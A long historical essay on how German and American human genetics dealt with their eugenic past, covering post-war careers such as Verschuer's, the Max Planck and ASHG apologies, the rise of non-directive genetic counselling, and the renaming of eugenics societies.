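During the war the authorities had promised Münster a professorship of "genetics and racial science". Verschuer insisted that his new post there be called the Chair for Human Genetics. Frankfurt's faculty had likewise assumed in 1945 that they could bring him back if they renamed his old institute. Lenz moved to Göttingen, where the human geneticist Peter Emil Becker later succeeded him.

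The work at Münster changed less than the name. Verschuer brought most of the Berlin institute's collection with him and resumed the twin studies he had begun in 1924. The DFG, whose predecessor had paid for the Auschwitz projects, gave him about 40,000 marks for these studies in his first three years. He also set out to record hereditary conditions across a region of 2.2 million people, with money from the ministry for atomic energy, which wanted to know whether radiation was raising mutation rates. The institute had started in a barrack, and within a decade it was the leading centre in West Germany.

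His opinions changed more than his methods. He gave up the claim that racial mixing caused degeneration and told an audience in 1968 that human rights should stand as a warning sign before any eugenic measure. He also attacked the proposals made at the 1962 London conference, where Francis Crick had suggested licences for having children. But he still favoured voluntary sterilisation on eugenic grounds in the 1966 book *Eugenik*, and he never publicly admitted what he had done under the Nazis.

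His rival Hans Nachtsheim is harder to judge. Nachtsheim, a rabbit geneticist at the Berlin institute, never joined the Nazi party. In 1947 he wrote that German scientists, with few exceptions, bore guilt comparable to that of the general staff. Foreign colleagues regarded him as untainted, and he became director of a Max Planck institute. But in 1943 he had carried out low-pressure experiments on children with epilepsy from a psychiatric institution, according to *Geschichtsbewusstsein und historische Verantwortung in der deutschen Humangenetik* (Krischel, Fangerau and Söhner, 2021), a study of how German human geneticists have treated their own history. After the war he maintained that the 1933 sterilisation law was not a Nazi injustice, and he campaigned for a new one. In 1963 he was still writing of a "duty" to practise eugenics.

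### The next generation

Krischel and colleagues drew on 29 interviews with German-speaking human geneticists, many of whom had trained under these men or their pupils. One remembered a mentor's warning that anyone who had been over 18 in 1945 was suspect until proved otherwise. The mentor named three professors he considered "clean": Friedrich Vogel in Heidelberg, Hans Weicker in Bonn and Widukind Lenz in Hamburg. A student who followed this advice could still end up working for the son of a racial hygienist, because Widukind's father was Fritz Lenz.

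Vogel was 20 when the war ended. He became the founding professor of human genetics at Heidelberg in 1962, and two years later he started the journal *Human Genetics* with the American geneticist Arno Motulsky. He edited it for more than 25 years, which gave German geneticists a regular place in international research. Laboratory methods were changing too, and even Verschuer's institute took up experimental chromosome research in the 1960s. Across Western Europe, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*, most of the clinicians involved became full-time medical geneticists in the 1970s and 1980s, with defined training and, in a growing number of countries, recognition as a medical specialty.

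Geneticists who worked with patients had to say whose interests they served, and critics outside the field were pressing the same question. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of these debates, describes how the German translation of the 1962 conference papers led critics to compare the new biology with Nazi eugenics. In 1969 human geneticists discussed their own history and ethical limits at a forum in Marburg. One of the interviewed geneticists recalled that audiences at his public lectures often asked how a woman's decision after a prenatal test differed from eugenics ordered by the state, so he had to work out an answer and defend it.

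### Historians, survivors and apologies

Benno Müller-Hill, a geneticist and professor in Cologne, did most to force the issue. In *Tödliche Wissenschaft* ("Murderous Science"), published in the 1980s, he argued that genetics had risen by suppressing its history on a gigantic scale. Butenandt, who had helped write the Stuttgart memorandum and later became president of the Max Planck Society, heard about the book while it was in preparation. He wrote to Verschuer's son that he feared it would revive accusations "long since" cleared up. Müller-Hill wore jeans and an untucked shirt to give a formal lecture to colleagues, and some of them walked out.

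Becker also wrote a history, published in 1988, that profiled his predecessor Lenz. Critics later accused Becker of concealing his own Nazi party membership, and a society of child neurologists took his name off a prize. The Nachtsheim prize also lost its name, after a winner used the acceptance speech to explain what Nachtsheim had stood for.

The Max Planck Society's brain research institute still held specimens from people murdered in the Nazi "euthanasia" programme, and in 1990 the society decided to bury them in Munich, according to its *History of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society under National Socialism*. In 1997 the society's president, the biologist Hubert Markl, appointed a commission led by two outside historians and gave it access to all the files. By 2007 the researchers had produced 17 volumes and 28 preprints, according to the society's *Researching and critically engaging with the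 past*.

Markl apologised in Berlin on 7 June 2001, in front of eight survivors of experiments in the camps. *Biomedical Sciences and Human Experimentation at Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes*, a Max Planck Society booklet that reprints the speeches, reports the commission's findings that Verschuer knew of the crimes at Auschwitz, used the victims for his research, and probably influenced how the crimes were carried out. Markl apologised separately for the decades of silence, because the scientists who kept quiet after 1945 had lived in a free country. He also doubted that anyone can apologise on behalf of a perpetrator who felt no remorse, and thought a scientist's most honest apology was to expose the guilt.

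Most of the survivors declined to forgive. Jona Laks, who spoke for an organisation of Mengele's twin victims, thanked Markl but said she had no authority to forgive on behalf of the dead, and that "forgiveness erases memory". She worried that the scientists wanted to clear up the crimes in order to forget them. Eva Mozes Kor, another twin, had forgiven the Nazis in 1995 and called it a way of healing herself, though she knew other survivors would be angry. The society has at least continued to speak about the subject. At a memorial ceremony in March 2023, Bernd Wirsing (2023), who had been its spokesman in 2001, recalled both Laks and the apology.

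The geneticists' professional body, the German Society of Human Genetics, was founded in 1987 and rejected the use of genetics for eugenic ends at its first congress in 1989. It made a much fuller statement on 14 July 2008, the 75th anniversary of the sterilisation law and fifteen years before its American counterpart apologised. In this statement, the *Erklärung der Deutschen Gesellschaft für Humangenetik* (2008), the society wrote that human geneticists had taken on "heavy guilt" by helping to draft, justify and carry out the law. It noted that several thousand people had died from the operations. It also admitted that the same people and ideas had at first carried on after 1945.

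The statement is weaker on the science. The society called the law's justification pseudoscientific and argued that the mathematicians and doctors of 1908 had already proved recessive conditions too widespread to breed out. But the 1908 result describes a population without selection. Punnett calculated how slowly selection works nine years later, and Fisher had a reply to his calculations. The argument also does not cover dominant conditions such as Huntington's disease, which the 1933 law also listed. If the main objection to forced sterilisation is that it would not have worked, the case against it is weaker for any condition where it might have worked.

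Alexander von Schwerin, in *Ist Genetik Pseudowissenschaft?* ("Is Genetics Pseudoscience?"), objects that calling Nazi race science "pseudoscience" was part of the post-war defence, because it implied that science had never collaborated. Nachtsheim had used the distinction between science and pseudoscience to save eugenics, calling racial ideology pseudoscience and the sterilisation law sound. Von Schwerin also suspects that human geneticists had a motive when he was writing, since they were claiming sole authority over genetic counselling and had reason to keep the word "eugenics" away from it. That motive is harder to prove, but his first point is persuasive, because Verschuer's twin research impressed even Muller, who refused to recommend him.

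### Did continuity hold the field back?

Von Schwerin says that German genetics lagged behind the international move to molecular methods for a long time, and that its moral reputation abroad stayed low for decades. The professors who kept their chairs may have contributed to the lag, but Germany had also driven out scientists such as the Jewish geneticist Richard Goldschmidt and then lost a war, and either could have slowed the field by itself. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* describes the post-war recovery in Western Europe as uneven but surprisingly rapid, and credits generous funding in many countries. Verschuer received some of this funding in Münster.

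The other reading is that new people and methods rescued the field, while the public reckoning came late or hardly at all. This fits the dates better, though "rescued" makes the change sound more deliberate than it was. Verschuer kept his post until he retired in 1965, and he died in 1969, the year of the Marburg forum. Krischel and colleagues observe that people with compromised pasts had little influence left by the 1980s, when the field began to examine its history in earnest. Butenandt died in 1995, two years before Markl appointed the commission. Markl said that colleagues had protected one another by not asking questions. Continuity of personnel may have done only modest damage to the research, but it delayed the field's examination of its past by about forty years.

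Different groups regained trust in German human genetics at very different speeds. Funders trusted Verschuer within months of his appointment, and by 1956 he was attending an international congress in Copenhagen. When the International Congress of Genetics met in Berlin in 2008, its organisers said the choice of city showed that lost trust had been restored. After the war, the Protestant church refused to call the court-ordered sterilisations illegal and, like the finance ministry, opposed compensating the victims. The federal government did not annul the courts' decisions until 1998. One geneticist told Krischel and colleagues about a family who came for counselling and asked for every record to be destroyed afterwards, because the Nazis had killed two of their relatives.

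## The American Society of Human Genetics, from 1948 to its 2023 apology

American human geneticists founded the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) in 1948, partly to distance their work from eugenics. Over the next two decades they elected several officers of the American Eugenics Society to lead it. In January 2023 ASHG apologised for its early leaders' part in eugenics and for its own repeated silence when others misused genetics. Its members had changed how they advised families long before ASHG was willing to say much in public.

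### The founders and the eugenicists

Human genetics had a poor reputation after World War II. The American Society of Human Genetics' *Facing Our History*, the report that accompanied the apology, describes a divided profession. Some geneticists thought humans too controversial and difficult to study. Some believed eugenic principles deserved more research, and others feared any further support for eugenics would taint the field. The society's founders hoped "sound research" would restore the field's credibility, and in 1949 they published the first issue of the *American Journal of Human Genetics*.

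Nine of the society's presidents also served as president or board member of the American Eugenics Society before it changed its name in 1972. They were Laurence Snyder, Lee Dice, Franz Kallmann, Clarence Oliver, Nash Herndon, Sheldon Reed, Clarke Fraser, Bentley Glass and Victor McKusick. Snyder, Oliver and Glass held office in both societies at once. In 1953 the two societies held a joint symposium on genetics and intelligence. The American Eugenics Society was by then moving away from ranking races and classes, but it still supported population control, sometimes by coercive methods.

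A seat on a board is weak evidence of what someone believed. Glass, for example, rejected theories of Black inferiority and supported desegregation. The presidents' own opinions are better evidence, and some of the harshest came from presidents outside the nine. Curt Stern, president in 1957, thought the state should institutionalise or sterilise people with "serious hereditary defects" who ignored advice not to have children. Madge Macklin, president in 1959, regarded people with inherited physical disabilities as a threat to public health. Among the nine, Kallmann wanted compulsory sterilisation for people with schizophrenia and their healthy relatives. Dice preferred voluntary sterilisation, except in "the most extreme cases of irresponsibility".

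Herndon advised North Carolina's sterilisation programme and performed involuntary operations for it. The state sterilised about 7,600 people and, unusually, increased the number of operations after the war. In the 1960s, 60% of the people it sterilised against their will were Black women. Herndon also pressed the society to name its highest honour after his mentor William Allan, who had favoured sterilisation as a way to reduce the state's "defective dependents". The Allan Award kept its name until 2023.

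### Hermann Muller, critic and advocate

The society's first president was Hermann Muller, who won a Nobel Prize in 1946 for his work on how radiation causes mutations. Carlson (2009), in *Hermann Joseph Muller*, calls him "both a critic and advocate of eugenics", and his laboratory work helps explain the criticism. He and his colleague Edgar Altenburg spent years studying a fruit-fly mutation that alters the shape of the wing. Its effect varied greatly from fly to fly, and they traced the variation to temperature and to several other genes that strengthened or weakened the effect. In the 1920s, after studying identical twins who had grown up apart, Muller argued that scientists knew very little about the genes behind human behaviour or how those genes interacted with the environment.

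Muller took this argument to the Third International Congress of Eugenics in New York in 1932. Charles Davenport, who had founded the Eugenics Record Office, tried and failed to keep Muller's paper off the programme. Muller told the delegates that their movement rested on the naive belief that the dominant classes and races were genetically superior. At the same congress, Macklin was one of the first to use the term "medical genetics", now the field's name. According to The DNA Exchange, a blog on genetic counselling, she argued that doctors who understood heredity would be more sympathetic to schemes to reduce the cost of caring for "the hereditary defective".

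Muller's paper also contained the sentence "That imbeciles should be sterilized is of course unquestionable". Resta and Paul point out that few scientists would have disagreed then. Muller objected to eugenics under capitalism. He thought nobody could separate the effects of nature and nurture in a class society, so eugenicists were bound to mistake privilege for good genes. He believed a classless society could practice eugenics properly. In *Out of the Night*, written in 1925 and published ten years later, he proposed inseminating large numbers of women with the sperm of men of outstanding intellect and character. He moved to the Soviet Union in 1934, tried to interest Stalin in the plan, and eventually fled the country.

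Muller objected to existing eugenics, but he took this as a reason to wait for better conditions and never gave up the aim. In the first issue of the society's journal he condemned eugenics for "translating biological prejudice into action". His 1949 presidential address asked carriers of the most harmful mutations to have no children. This was consistent with his criticism, because he meant the choice to be voluntary and to apply regardless of race or class. In the early 1960s he campaigned for a sperm bank stocked by Nobel laureates and other eminent scientists, an idea he called "germinal choice". *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* recounts that critics asked who would have the authority to choose the donors, and that religious writers accused him of playing God.

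### From heredity clinics to genetic counselling

Many of the society's early leaders expected good advice to make compulsion largely unnecessary. Dice, who ran a heredity clinic at the University of Michigan, thought that anyone who knew of a high risk of passing on a serious defect would have to be "an abnormal person indeed" to have children anyway (Nursing Clio, 2012). He apparently did not consider that some parents might accept a disabled child.

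Sheldon Reed invented the term "genetic counseling" in 1947, the year he took over the Dight Institute for Human Genetics at the University of Minnesota. The term replaced "genetic hygiene" and "genetic advice", and Wertz and Fletcher write in *Counseling* that the founders of the practice wanted to avoid accusations of coercion. Paul (1997), in *From Eugenics to Medical Genetics*, quotes Reed's later explanation that he had meant "a kind of genetic social work without eugenic connotations". Reed said that eugenics served society, while counseling served individual families as they saw their own interests. But he never denied that he also cared about improving the population. Houtz and Mueller (2025), in *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education*, add that he hoped to prevent disability by telling couples their risks. He was compassionate and took trouble to show parents that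 they were not to blame.

*The emergence of the "genetic counseling" profession* describes other counsellors of the time as also rejecting eugenic practices while still wanting to improve heredity and eliminate disease. In its first twenty years, then, genetic counselling was partly a rebranding of eugenics. Counsellors used gentler methods but still hoped for fewer births of affected children.

The aim of genetic counselling changed when different people took it up. In 1969 Sarah Lawrence College in New York opened the first master's programme in the field. Paul notes that Melissa Richter, a physiologist, suggested the programme, Joan Marks, a psychiatric social worker, directed it, and the founders had little connection with the leading figures in human genetics. Most of the new counsellors were women. Partly to distinguish themselves from eugenics, they made respect for the patient's own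 decision their guiding principle and developed the ideal of "non-directive" counselling, in which the counsellor helps patients decide without steering them towards a choice that the counsellor or the clinic prefers. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* dates the principle to the end of the 1960s in the United States and the 1980s elsewhere, and also attributes it to the women's movement and a wider reaction against paternalistic doctors.

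The society adopted much of this in 1975. *Genetic counseling*, an account of how the practice developed in Germany, quotes the definition that a society committee wrote that year, which describes counselling as "a communication process" about the human problems of genetic disorders. Under this definition, the counsellor should help the family understand the medical facts, the role of heredity and the ways of dealing with the risk, and then choose a course of action. The definition contains no target for the number of affected births, although researchers continued to judge counselling partly by that number into the 1980s.

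Disability activists doubted that the field's break with eugenics was complete. Prenatal testing spread in the 1970s and 1980s, and a common justification was that terminations saved public money. In 1999 Adrienne Asch, a social psychologist who had been blind since infancy, and the bioethicist Erik Parens set out two objections. One was that ending a pregnancy because of a diagnosis is wrong, for instance because it expresses a low view of disabled people's lives. The other was that parents often decide based on false information about what those lives are like. Disabled people disagree about testing and selective termination. Houtz and Mueller cite a 2018 study in which people who identified more strongly with their disability took a more negative view of selective termination, but other studies have found general support for testing. Better information would answer the second objection,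 but a counsellor's neutrality does little to answer the first, because someone has chosen which conditions to test for before the couple arrives.

### The committee that made no statements

In 1964 the society considered answering William Shockley, a Nobel-winning physicist who claimed that Black Americans were genetically inferior in intelligence. Its leaders decided against a statement because they doubted that members would agree and thought the literature on race and intelligence was biased. *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* reports that Stanford University's geneticists were quicker to respond, writing to the medical school's magazine to reject Shockley's argument as a "pseudo-scientific justification for class and race prejudice".

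The society set up a Social Issues Committee in 1967, but its main complaint was that state legislatures had not consulted geneticists before ordering that newborns be tested for phenylketonuria, an inherited condition that causes intellectual disability unless the child keeps to a special diet. In the American Society of Human Genetics' *Recommendations to the Society* (1968), the committee made the cautious proposal that it should pass subjects for study to the National Academy of Sciences and "not issue public statements on its own initiative", though members could speak in their own names.

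The committee gave three reasons. It would be hard to show that a public position reflected the considered view of the whole membership, the society existed mainly so that scientists could communicate with each other, and the most important social questions needed wider expertise than geneticists had. These are respectable reasons, but members also had professional interests to protect. Abortion was a bitter political issue closely tied to prenatal diagnosis, and the committee worried that public controversy would revive the memory of eugenics.

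The committee lapsed in 1968. The society revived it the following year because the psychologist Arthur Jensen had published an article suggesting that genes partly explained the gap in average IQ scores between Black and white Americans. Even so, the American Society of Human Genetics' *Agenda* (1969) for an October meeting includes the question "Should Jensen report be considered by us?" The members were worried about Jensen's methods but issued no statement, because they "could not categorically state that Jensen is wrong". According to the minutes of a conference call in March 1970, the members first planned a symposium on prenatal diagnosis, then left the reply to Jensen to Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Walter Bodmer, who defended Ronald Fisher fifty years later.

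The committee could say that Jensen's evidence was inadequate without proving him wrong, which nobody could do in 1969. It encouraged members to write this as individuals. In 1970 Jensen testified to Congress beside opponents of school integration, and segregationists used his work in their campaigns. In 1974 he spoke on a heritability panel at the society's annual meeting.

The Genetics Society of America, a separate body with about 2,600 members, did issue a statement on race and intelligence. *The Cyclical Return of the IQ Controversy* (Serpico, 2021) traces its drafts from 1973 to 1976. In the first draft, the writers blamed geneticists' past silence for helping discriminatory policies to succeed, and said in capital letters that there was no convincing evidence of a genetic difference in intelligence between races. Members demanded changes, and each version was more impartial and less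 informative than the last. The society published the final text only in its own journal, *Genetics*, and it had little influence. The human geneticists' silence on Jensen therefore probably harmed the public debate less than it might seem, because any statement their members could have agreed on would have been weak too.

The harm was clearer with sickle cell disease, a painful recessive blood disorder. Carriers have sickle cell trait and are usually healthy. In the early 1970s several states passed screening laws that relied on tests that could not distinguish the disease from the trait, and some of the laws were worded to apply only to Black people. The laws did not guarantee confidential results or counselling. Insurers, employers and the armed forces turned away people with the trait. James Bowman, who directed a sickle cell centre in Chicago and later joined the committee, called the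 laws "more harmful than beneficial".

Geneticists could explain the difference between a carrier and a patient without agreeing on race and intelligence. Robert Murray of Howard University, a member of the committee, wrote to the society's president in 1972 that if screening went wrong, "we must share part of the responsibility" unless the society took a public stand. In London in 1934, the Genetical Society had likewise declined to comment on a plain question of heredity because it feared a split. Murray's side had more success than Richardson's. At the 1973 annual meeting, the American society's members insisted on a more active committee, which later opposed sex testing in international sport and federal rules that stopped publicly funded family planning clinics from offering abortion as an option.

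### Ethics, coercion and discrimination

From 1990 the Human Genome Project, the effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, drew much more attention to how people might use genetic information. Its American funders, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, had a joint working group on the ethical, legal and social implications of the research. When Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray revived the argument about race and IQ in *The Bell Curve* (1994), the working group wrote a rebuttal. The American Society of Human Genetics declined to endorse it, saying that it did not understand the book's methods well enough, although its journal printed the rebuttal in 1996. The working group had done what the society had avoided since 1964, and the society gave much the same excuse as before.

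The society also seems to have stayed out of the 1990s dispute over the Human Genome Diversity Project, which planned to collect DNA from isolated Indigenous populations. In 1995 a coalition of Indigenous groups declared its opposition, fearing that others would patent and profit from their genes. Cavalli-Sforza, the society's president in 1989, led the project. In Arizona, meanwhile, university researchers collected samples from the Havasupai tribe for a diabetes study and then used them, without consent, to study schizophrenia, migration and inbreeding. The tribe sued in 2004, and in 2010 won $700,000 and the return of the samples. Two of the society's presidents discussed the case in their annual addresses.

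The society issued its first formal statement on eugenics in 1999. Lewis's *Genetics Society Offers Thoughts for Future* links the statement to the blurring of the line between eugenics and genetic research. The society said that it "deplores laws, governmental regulations, and any other coercive effort" to restrict reproductive freedom on genetic grounds. This covers everything that North Carolina did but not Dice's clinic or Muller's sperm bank, which relied on persuasion. The statement therefore effectively treated eugenics narrowly, as something that governments force on people.

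The society was bolder about discrimination. In 1993 it joined other genetics bodies in asking Hillary Clinton to include a ban on genetic discrimination in her plans for national health care. It then supported the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act from its first version in 1995 until it passed in 2008. The act stops health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people or requiring them to take genetic tests. It gave Americans some of the protection that people with sickle cell trait had lacked in the 1970s. The act also served the society's interests, because people who feared for their jobs or insurance were avoiding tests and refusing to join studies.

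The society's later statements on race were firmer. When James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, made remarks about the intelligence of Africans in 2007, the society called them "tragically misguided and without scientific foundation", though only after he had apologised. In 2018 and 2020 it denounced white supremacists' use of genetics.

### The 2023 review and apology

The board approved a review of the society's history in 2020, after the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, and launched it in 2021. With help from a contractor, staff searched hundreds of sources, including journal articles, presidential addresses, letters and interviews, and followed references from one to the next. They called this an environmental scan. A panel of 13 geneticists, historians and other scholars met four times to discuss the findings and suggest actions. The society also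 held one "community dialogue", where members heard early results and made suggestions. The review concentrated on the United States since 1948, and the board said from the start that it would not be exhaustive.

The American Society of Human Genetics found no position it had taken that directly helped the eugenics movement, but it also found no record of a strong stand against letting eugenicists join or speak. The most serious findings concerned its presidents' records and its years of silence on race and IQ, sickle cell screening, and the claim that men with an extra Y chromosome were prone to crime. The society's panel recommended an apology.

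The board of the American Society of Human Genetics apologized in January 2023 for some leaders' part in promoting eugenics and for the society's own "reticence and silence". It called the silence "a choice, a fault of omission". In its press release, *ASHG Documents and Apologizes for Past Harms of Human Genetics Research* (2023), the society promised to publish the report in its journal, teach the history at meetings and in training, and make its leadership more diverse. It also suspended the use of personal names for its awards and said that its plan for 2024–28 would include further steps.

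### What the historians objected to

Resta and Paul welcomed the acknowledgement but thought the history was poor. The report repeated the story that Nazi crimes ended support for eugenics, and it defined eugenics as a belief that breeding could eliminate undesirable traits. This definition leaves out every attempt to encourage births, including Muller's sperm scheme. It also misstates what eugenicists expected. After about 1920, few of them thought they could eliminate a trait, but like Fisher, they thought reducing it was worthwhile.

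The report also wrongly listed abortion among the measures eugenicists promoted. Leading American eugenicists said little about abortion and mostly condemned it, and the American Eugenics Society's 1926 catechism called it murder. The mistake matters politically because opponents of abortion cite the supposed link to eugenics, and Justice Clarence Thomas relied on it in a 2019 Supreme Court opinion.

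Resta and Paul criticized the report most harshly for its treatment of Muller. It quoted his attacks on race and class prejudice and presented him as an opponent of eugenics, without mentioning his own eugenic plans. They called this the most "egregiously distorted" part, and that seems right, since he had set out one of those plans from the society's own platform. The board had warned that the review would not be exhaustive, which is a fair answer to complaints about omissions in general but a poor one here, because the report chose Muller as its first example of a critic. Dividing the presidents into supporters and critics also made the past look easier to judge than it was.

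They also asked why the society had taken thirty years to acknowledge what historians had already published in readable books. In its statement, the board ties the review to the events of 2020 and concedes that the society's recent steps towards equity were sometimes due mainly to pressure from outside and inside. This explains why the review happened when it did, but does little to explain why it took so long.

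### What followed

The society published the report, as promised, in the *American Journal of Human Genetics* on 2 March 2023 as *Facing Our History*. Later that year it removed personal names from all its awards, so the Allan Award became the Lifetime Achievement Award and the Curt Stern Award became the Scientific Achievement Award. The panel had asked the society to find out which awards honoured eugenicists. *ASHG Board Affirms Role of ASHG Awards to Recognize Excellence* instead explained that descriptive names express the society's values more clearly, so the board did not have to judge any individual. The change also removed Arno Motulsky's and Barton Childs's names from the education award, although the panel's report had not accused either man of supporting eugenics. The awards continue under their new names, and *Nominations for the 2026 ASHG Professional Awards* invited entries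 until 17 April 2026. The society's promises on teaching, leadership and advocacy had no measurable targets, which makes them harder to check.

The first reactions were favourable. In Smithsonian magazine's *Genetics Society Issues Apology for Ties to Eugenics and Racism*, the historian Erik Peterson called the report "a great first step" and hoped the society would press universities to teach this history to genetics students. Brendan Lee, the society's president, hoped trust would build over time. The report estimated that people of non-European ancestry make up only 13.5% of participants in genomic studies, and attributed this partly to mistrust.

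The apology was also less direct than the one in Berlin in 2001, when Hubert Markl spoke in front of eight survivors. The American society published its apology as a board statement. Its panel had suggested talks with the groups that human genetics had harmed, but the board left that for later consultation.

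## The eugenics societies that changed their names

The eugenics societies could not describe eugenics as a mistake they had outgrown, as geneticists could, because it was both their purpose and their name. The American Eugenics Society, whose officers had included nine presidents of the human geneticists' society, kept the word in its name until 1972, and its British counterpart did so until 1989. Long before then, a leader of each society had advised colleagues to pursue eugenics without talking about it, and critics have been suspicious of the new names since they were adopted.

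| Year | What changed | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | American journal | *Eugenical News* | *Eugenics Quarterly* |
| 1968–69 | British journal | *Eugenics Review* | *Journal of Biosocial Science* |
| 1969 | American journal | *Eugenics Quarterly* | *Social Biology* |
| 1972 | American society | American Eugenics Society | Society for the Study of Social Biology |
| 1989 | British society | Eugenics Society | Galton Institute |
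| 2021 | British society | Galton Institute | Adelphi Genetics Forum |

*The Eugenics Society Archives in the Contemporary Medical Archives Centre* (Hall, 1990) dates the new journal to 1969 and the Galton Institute name to 1988, while Sear gives 1968 and 1989.

### Osborn's eugenics without experts

Frederick Osborn, a wealthy New Yorker who had taught himself population science, led the reform of the American Eugenics Society from the 1930s. Around 1940, Time's *Eugenics for Democracy* introduced him as a leader of the new "environmental eugenics" and contrasted him with his late uncle, the palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn, who had thought Anglo-Saxons superior to everyone else.

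Osborn thought that eugenicists knew too little about heredity to rank classes or races, and that they had discredited themselves by trying. He wanted welfare, schooling and contraception for everyone. He expected that poor and unsuccessful couples would then have fewer unplanned children and capable couples would have the larger families they wanted, without anyone having to judge who was fit to be a parent. In the 1960s some surveys seemed to support him. Ramsden reports that among couples who planned their births, the more intelligent had more children, while among couples who did not, the more intelligent had fewer.

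The plan improves a population's genes only if successful people have better ones. Osborn and his allies hoped that equal opportunity would make this true, but many of them seem to have assumed it already was. Hermann Muller had warned eugenicists against that assumption in 1932.

Osborn was careful about presentation. In 1937 he advised eugenicists not to call themselves scientists, because it would antagonise the specialists. He welcomed in print the decline of the old eugenics. In 1954 he wrote to Nash Herndon, who had performed sterilisations for North Carolina, that Nazi excesses no more deserved the name "eugenics" than the Soviet system deserved to be called a democracy. He also saw that demographers' surveys could serve eugenic aims without anyone raising the "eugenic question", since they would show that poorer couples wanted contraception. This was one reason he worked so hard on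 the Population Council, the research body he helped to found and later ran.

Some of Osborn's private views were closer to the old eugenics. In a 1954 draft called "Eugenics Credo", he wrote that each race had its own contribution to make and that a single mixed race would endanger further evolution. He refused to publish it because he was afraid of raising "the ghosts of the old racial and social class bias". He worried particularly about what two anti-racist geneticists, L. C. Dunn and Theodosius Dobzhansky, would think of him.

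### The vote of 1972

For most of the 1960s Osborn tried to restore the reputation of the word "eugenics," which had already put off potential members of the society. James Neel, perhaps the leading human geneticist in the country, declined to join in 1953. He did not question the society's objectives, but he doubted it was time to act on them and disliked what the word had come to mean.

The society then broadened its programme and attracted better-known scientists. Between 1964 and 1969 the Population Council paid for five conferences in Princeton, where geneticists and demographers discussed who marries whom, who has children and how intelligence relates to both. Dobzhansky joined the board, as did the geneticist Richard Lewontin and several prominent demographers. They rejected Muller's proposals, and Newton Morton, an ally of Muller's, resigned over a 1961 statement of the society's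 new position. Dobzhansky served as a director from 1964 to 1973, but the memoirs published after his death did not list the society among his affiliations.

*The future of human heredity* (Osborn, 1968) still had the subtitle *An introduction to eugenics in modern society*, and Dobzhansky wrote in the preface that Osborn would make the name of eugenics "respectable again". Yet in the same year Osborn wrote that eugenic goals were most likely to be reached under another name.

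William Shockley and Arthur Jensen did the most to end Osborn's attempt to rescue eugenics. Osborn had warned Shockley in 1966 that his claims about Black Americans would provoke attacks on the scientists doing patient work in the field. By 1971 two of the society's future officers, L. Erlenmeyer-Kimling and Irving Gottesman, were writing that Osborn's new eugenics might never escape "the stigma of its past". The members voted for the new name by 94 to 15, with one abstention. Dudley Kirk, the president, reported that many of them felt the old name had "hindered the purposes of the Society" through misunderstandings they could not correct. Carl Bajema, who studied intelligence and family size, objected strongly, and Osborn partly sympathized with him.

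The society registered its old name, "American Eugenics Society," under New York law so that racists could not take it. Osborn told his son that the name would stay in "deep freeze until someone trustworthy comes along" to run it.

Two sociologists, Markle and Fox, soon called the change an exercise in public relations. Osborn replied that the new name reflected a real shift in thinking, because nobody could study genetic change apart from cultural change. But he also called voluntary birth control one of the "great eugenic advances of our time", and said that promoting it for eugenic reasons would have held it back. His scientific explanation is plausible, given the society's discussions at Princeton. But his remark about birth control, along with the name in storage, suggests that Markle and Fox were largely right about Osborn himself.

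### Blacker and "crypto-eugenics"

Carlos Blacker, a doctor, became general secretary of the British society in the early 1930s. The society never had more than 800 members, but a large legacy from a sheep farmer named Henry Twitchin in 1930 meant it could afford a London headquarters, a library, paid staff and research grants.

Blacker's reform programme resembled Osborn's. He wanted voluntary sterilisation and better contraception, and he wanted to keep British eugenics separate from both Nazi Germany and the compulsory American programmes. Aylward and McGuire describe one early case, in which a man they call H asked for help getting sterilised. Blacker tried a surgeon at Guy's Hospital, who refused because the operation might be illegal there, and then found one in Leicester who would do it privately. Members of the society's council paid the bill themselves. The operation took place in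 February 1931, and Blacker reported its "very satisfactory results" in the *Eugenics Review*. Sterilising one man could have no measurable effect on the nation's heredity, but the case was good publicity.

In 1935 Blacker tried and failed to remove the word "eugenics" from the society's name. He thought, correctly, that the association with German fascism would damage the cause. Membership dwindled through the 1940s and 1950s, and recruitment drives had little success.

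*Burying Galton to save eugenics* (Sutherland, 2020) describes Blacker's next proposal, which campaigners quote. He recommended that the society "pursue eugenic ends by less obvious means", a policy he called "crypto-eugenics" and thought was already working for the American society. In February 1960 the council resolved to pursue crypto-eugenics "vigorously" and to give more money to the Family Planning Association and the International Planned Parenthood Federation. Around the same time, according to Sutherland, it decided to find a less evocative name, such as the Galton Society.

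Sutherland is not a neutral source. His essay appears on a website named after Halliday Sutherland, the doctor who fought the birth control campaigner Marie Stopes in a libel trial in 1923, and it treats contraception and abortion as part of the eugenic programme. But he takes the quotations from "Activities of the Eugenics Society", a history by Faith Schenk and A. S. Parkes in the society's own *Eugenics Review* for September 1968. Hall lists that article as further reading, and Wellcome Collection's *Eugenics Society*, the catalogue of the society's papers, recommends it as a fuller account. The evidence for the policy therefore does not depend on a hostile source. The society also did not keep the policy very secret, since it printed it for its readers eight years later.

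The Eugenics Society's council adopted crypto-eugenics 29 years before the organisation changed its name. Osborn similarly did his quietest work through the Population Council while he was leading a society that still had "eugenics" in its name. Both men used other organisations as cover, so neither needed to rename his own society for that purpose.

### Did the aims survive?

Ramsden's work on Osborn's letters is the best evidence that the American society's aims survived in the 1960s. The society publicly kept its distance from sperm banks, and in 1966 it decided against a meeting on them and other controversial proposals. Osborn told Dobzhansky that such a meeting would only publicize Muller's idea. But he wrote to Curt Stern that he and three colleagues had met Muller and Robert Graham, the businessman who later set up a sperm bank. Osborn explained that the donors would come from successful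 families, but there would be "no mention of 'superiority'", even though "in a sense they would be superior".

This evidence concerns Osborn and his circle, but the society's members and its journal were more mixed. Lewontin, one of the society's best geneticists, criticised Dobzhansky in the 1970s for failing to see the politics in biological theories of inequality. In 1961 *Eugenics Quarterly* published Louis Henry's work on natural fertility (fertility among couples who do not deliberately limit their families), which Sear describes as foundational for demography. The journal therefore published ordinary scholarship before it changed its title, and the change is not proof that it published nothing else afterwards. People who wanted to argue openly for inherited differences between races had *Mankind Quarterly*, founded in 1960, which probably made it easier for the older journals to move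 away from the subject.

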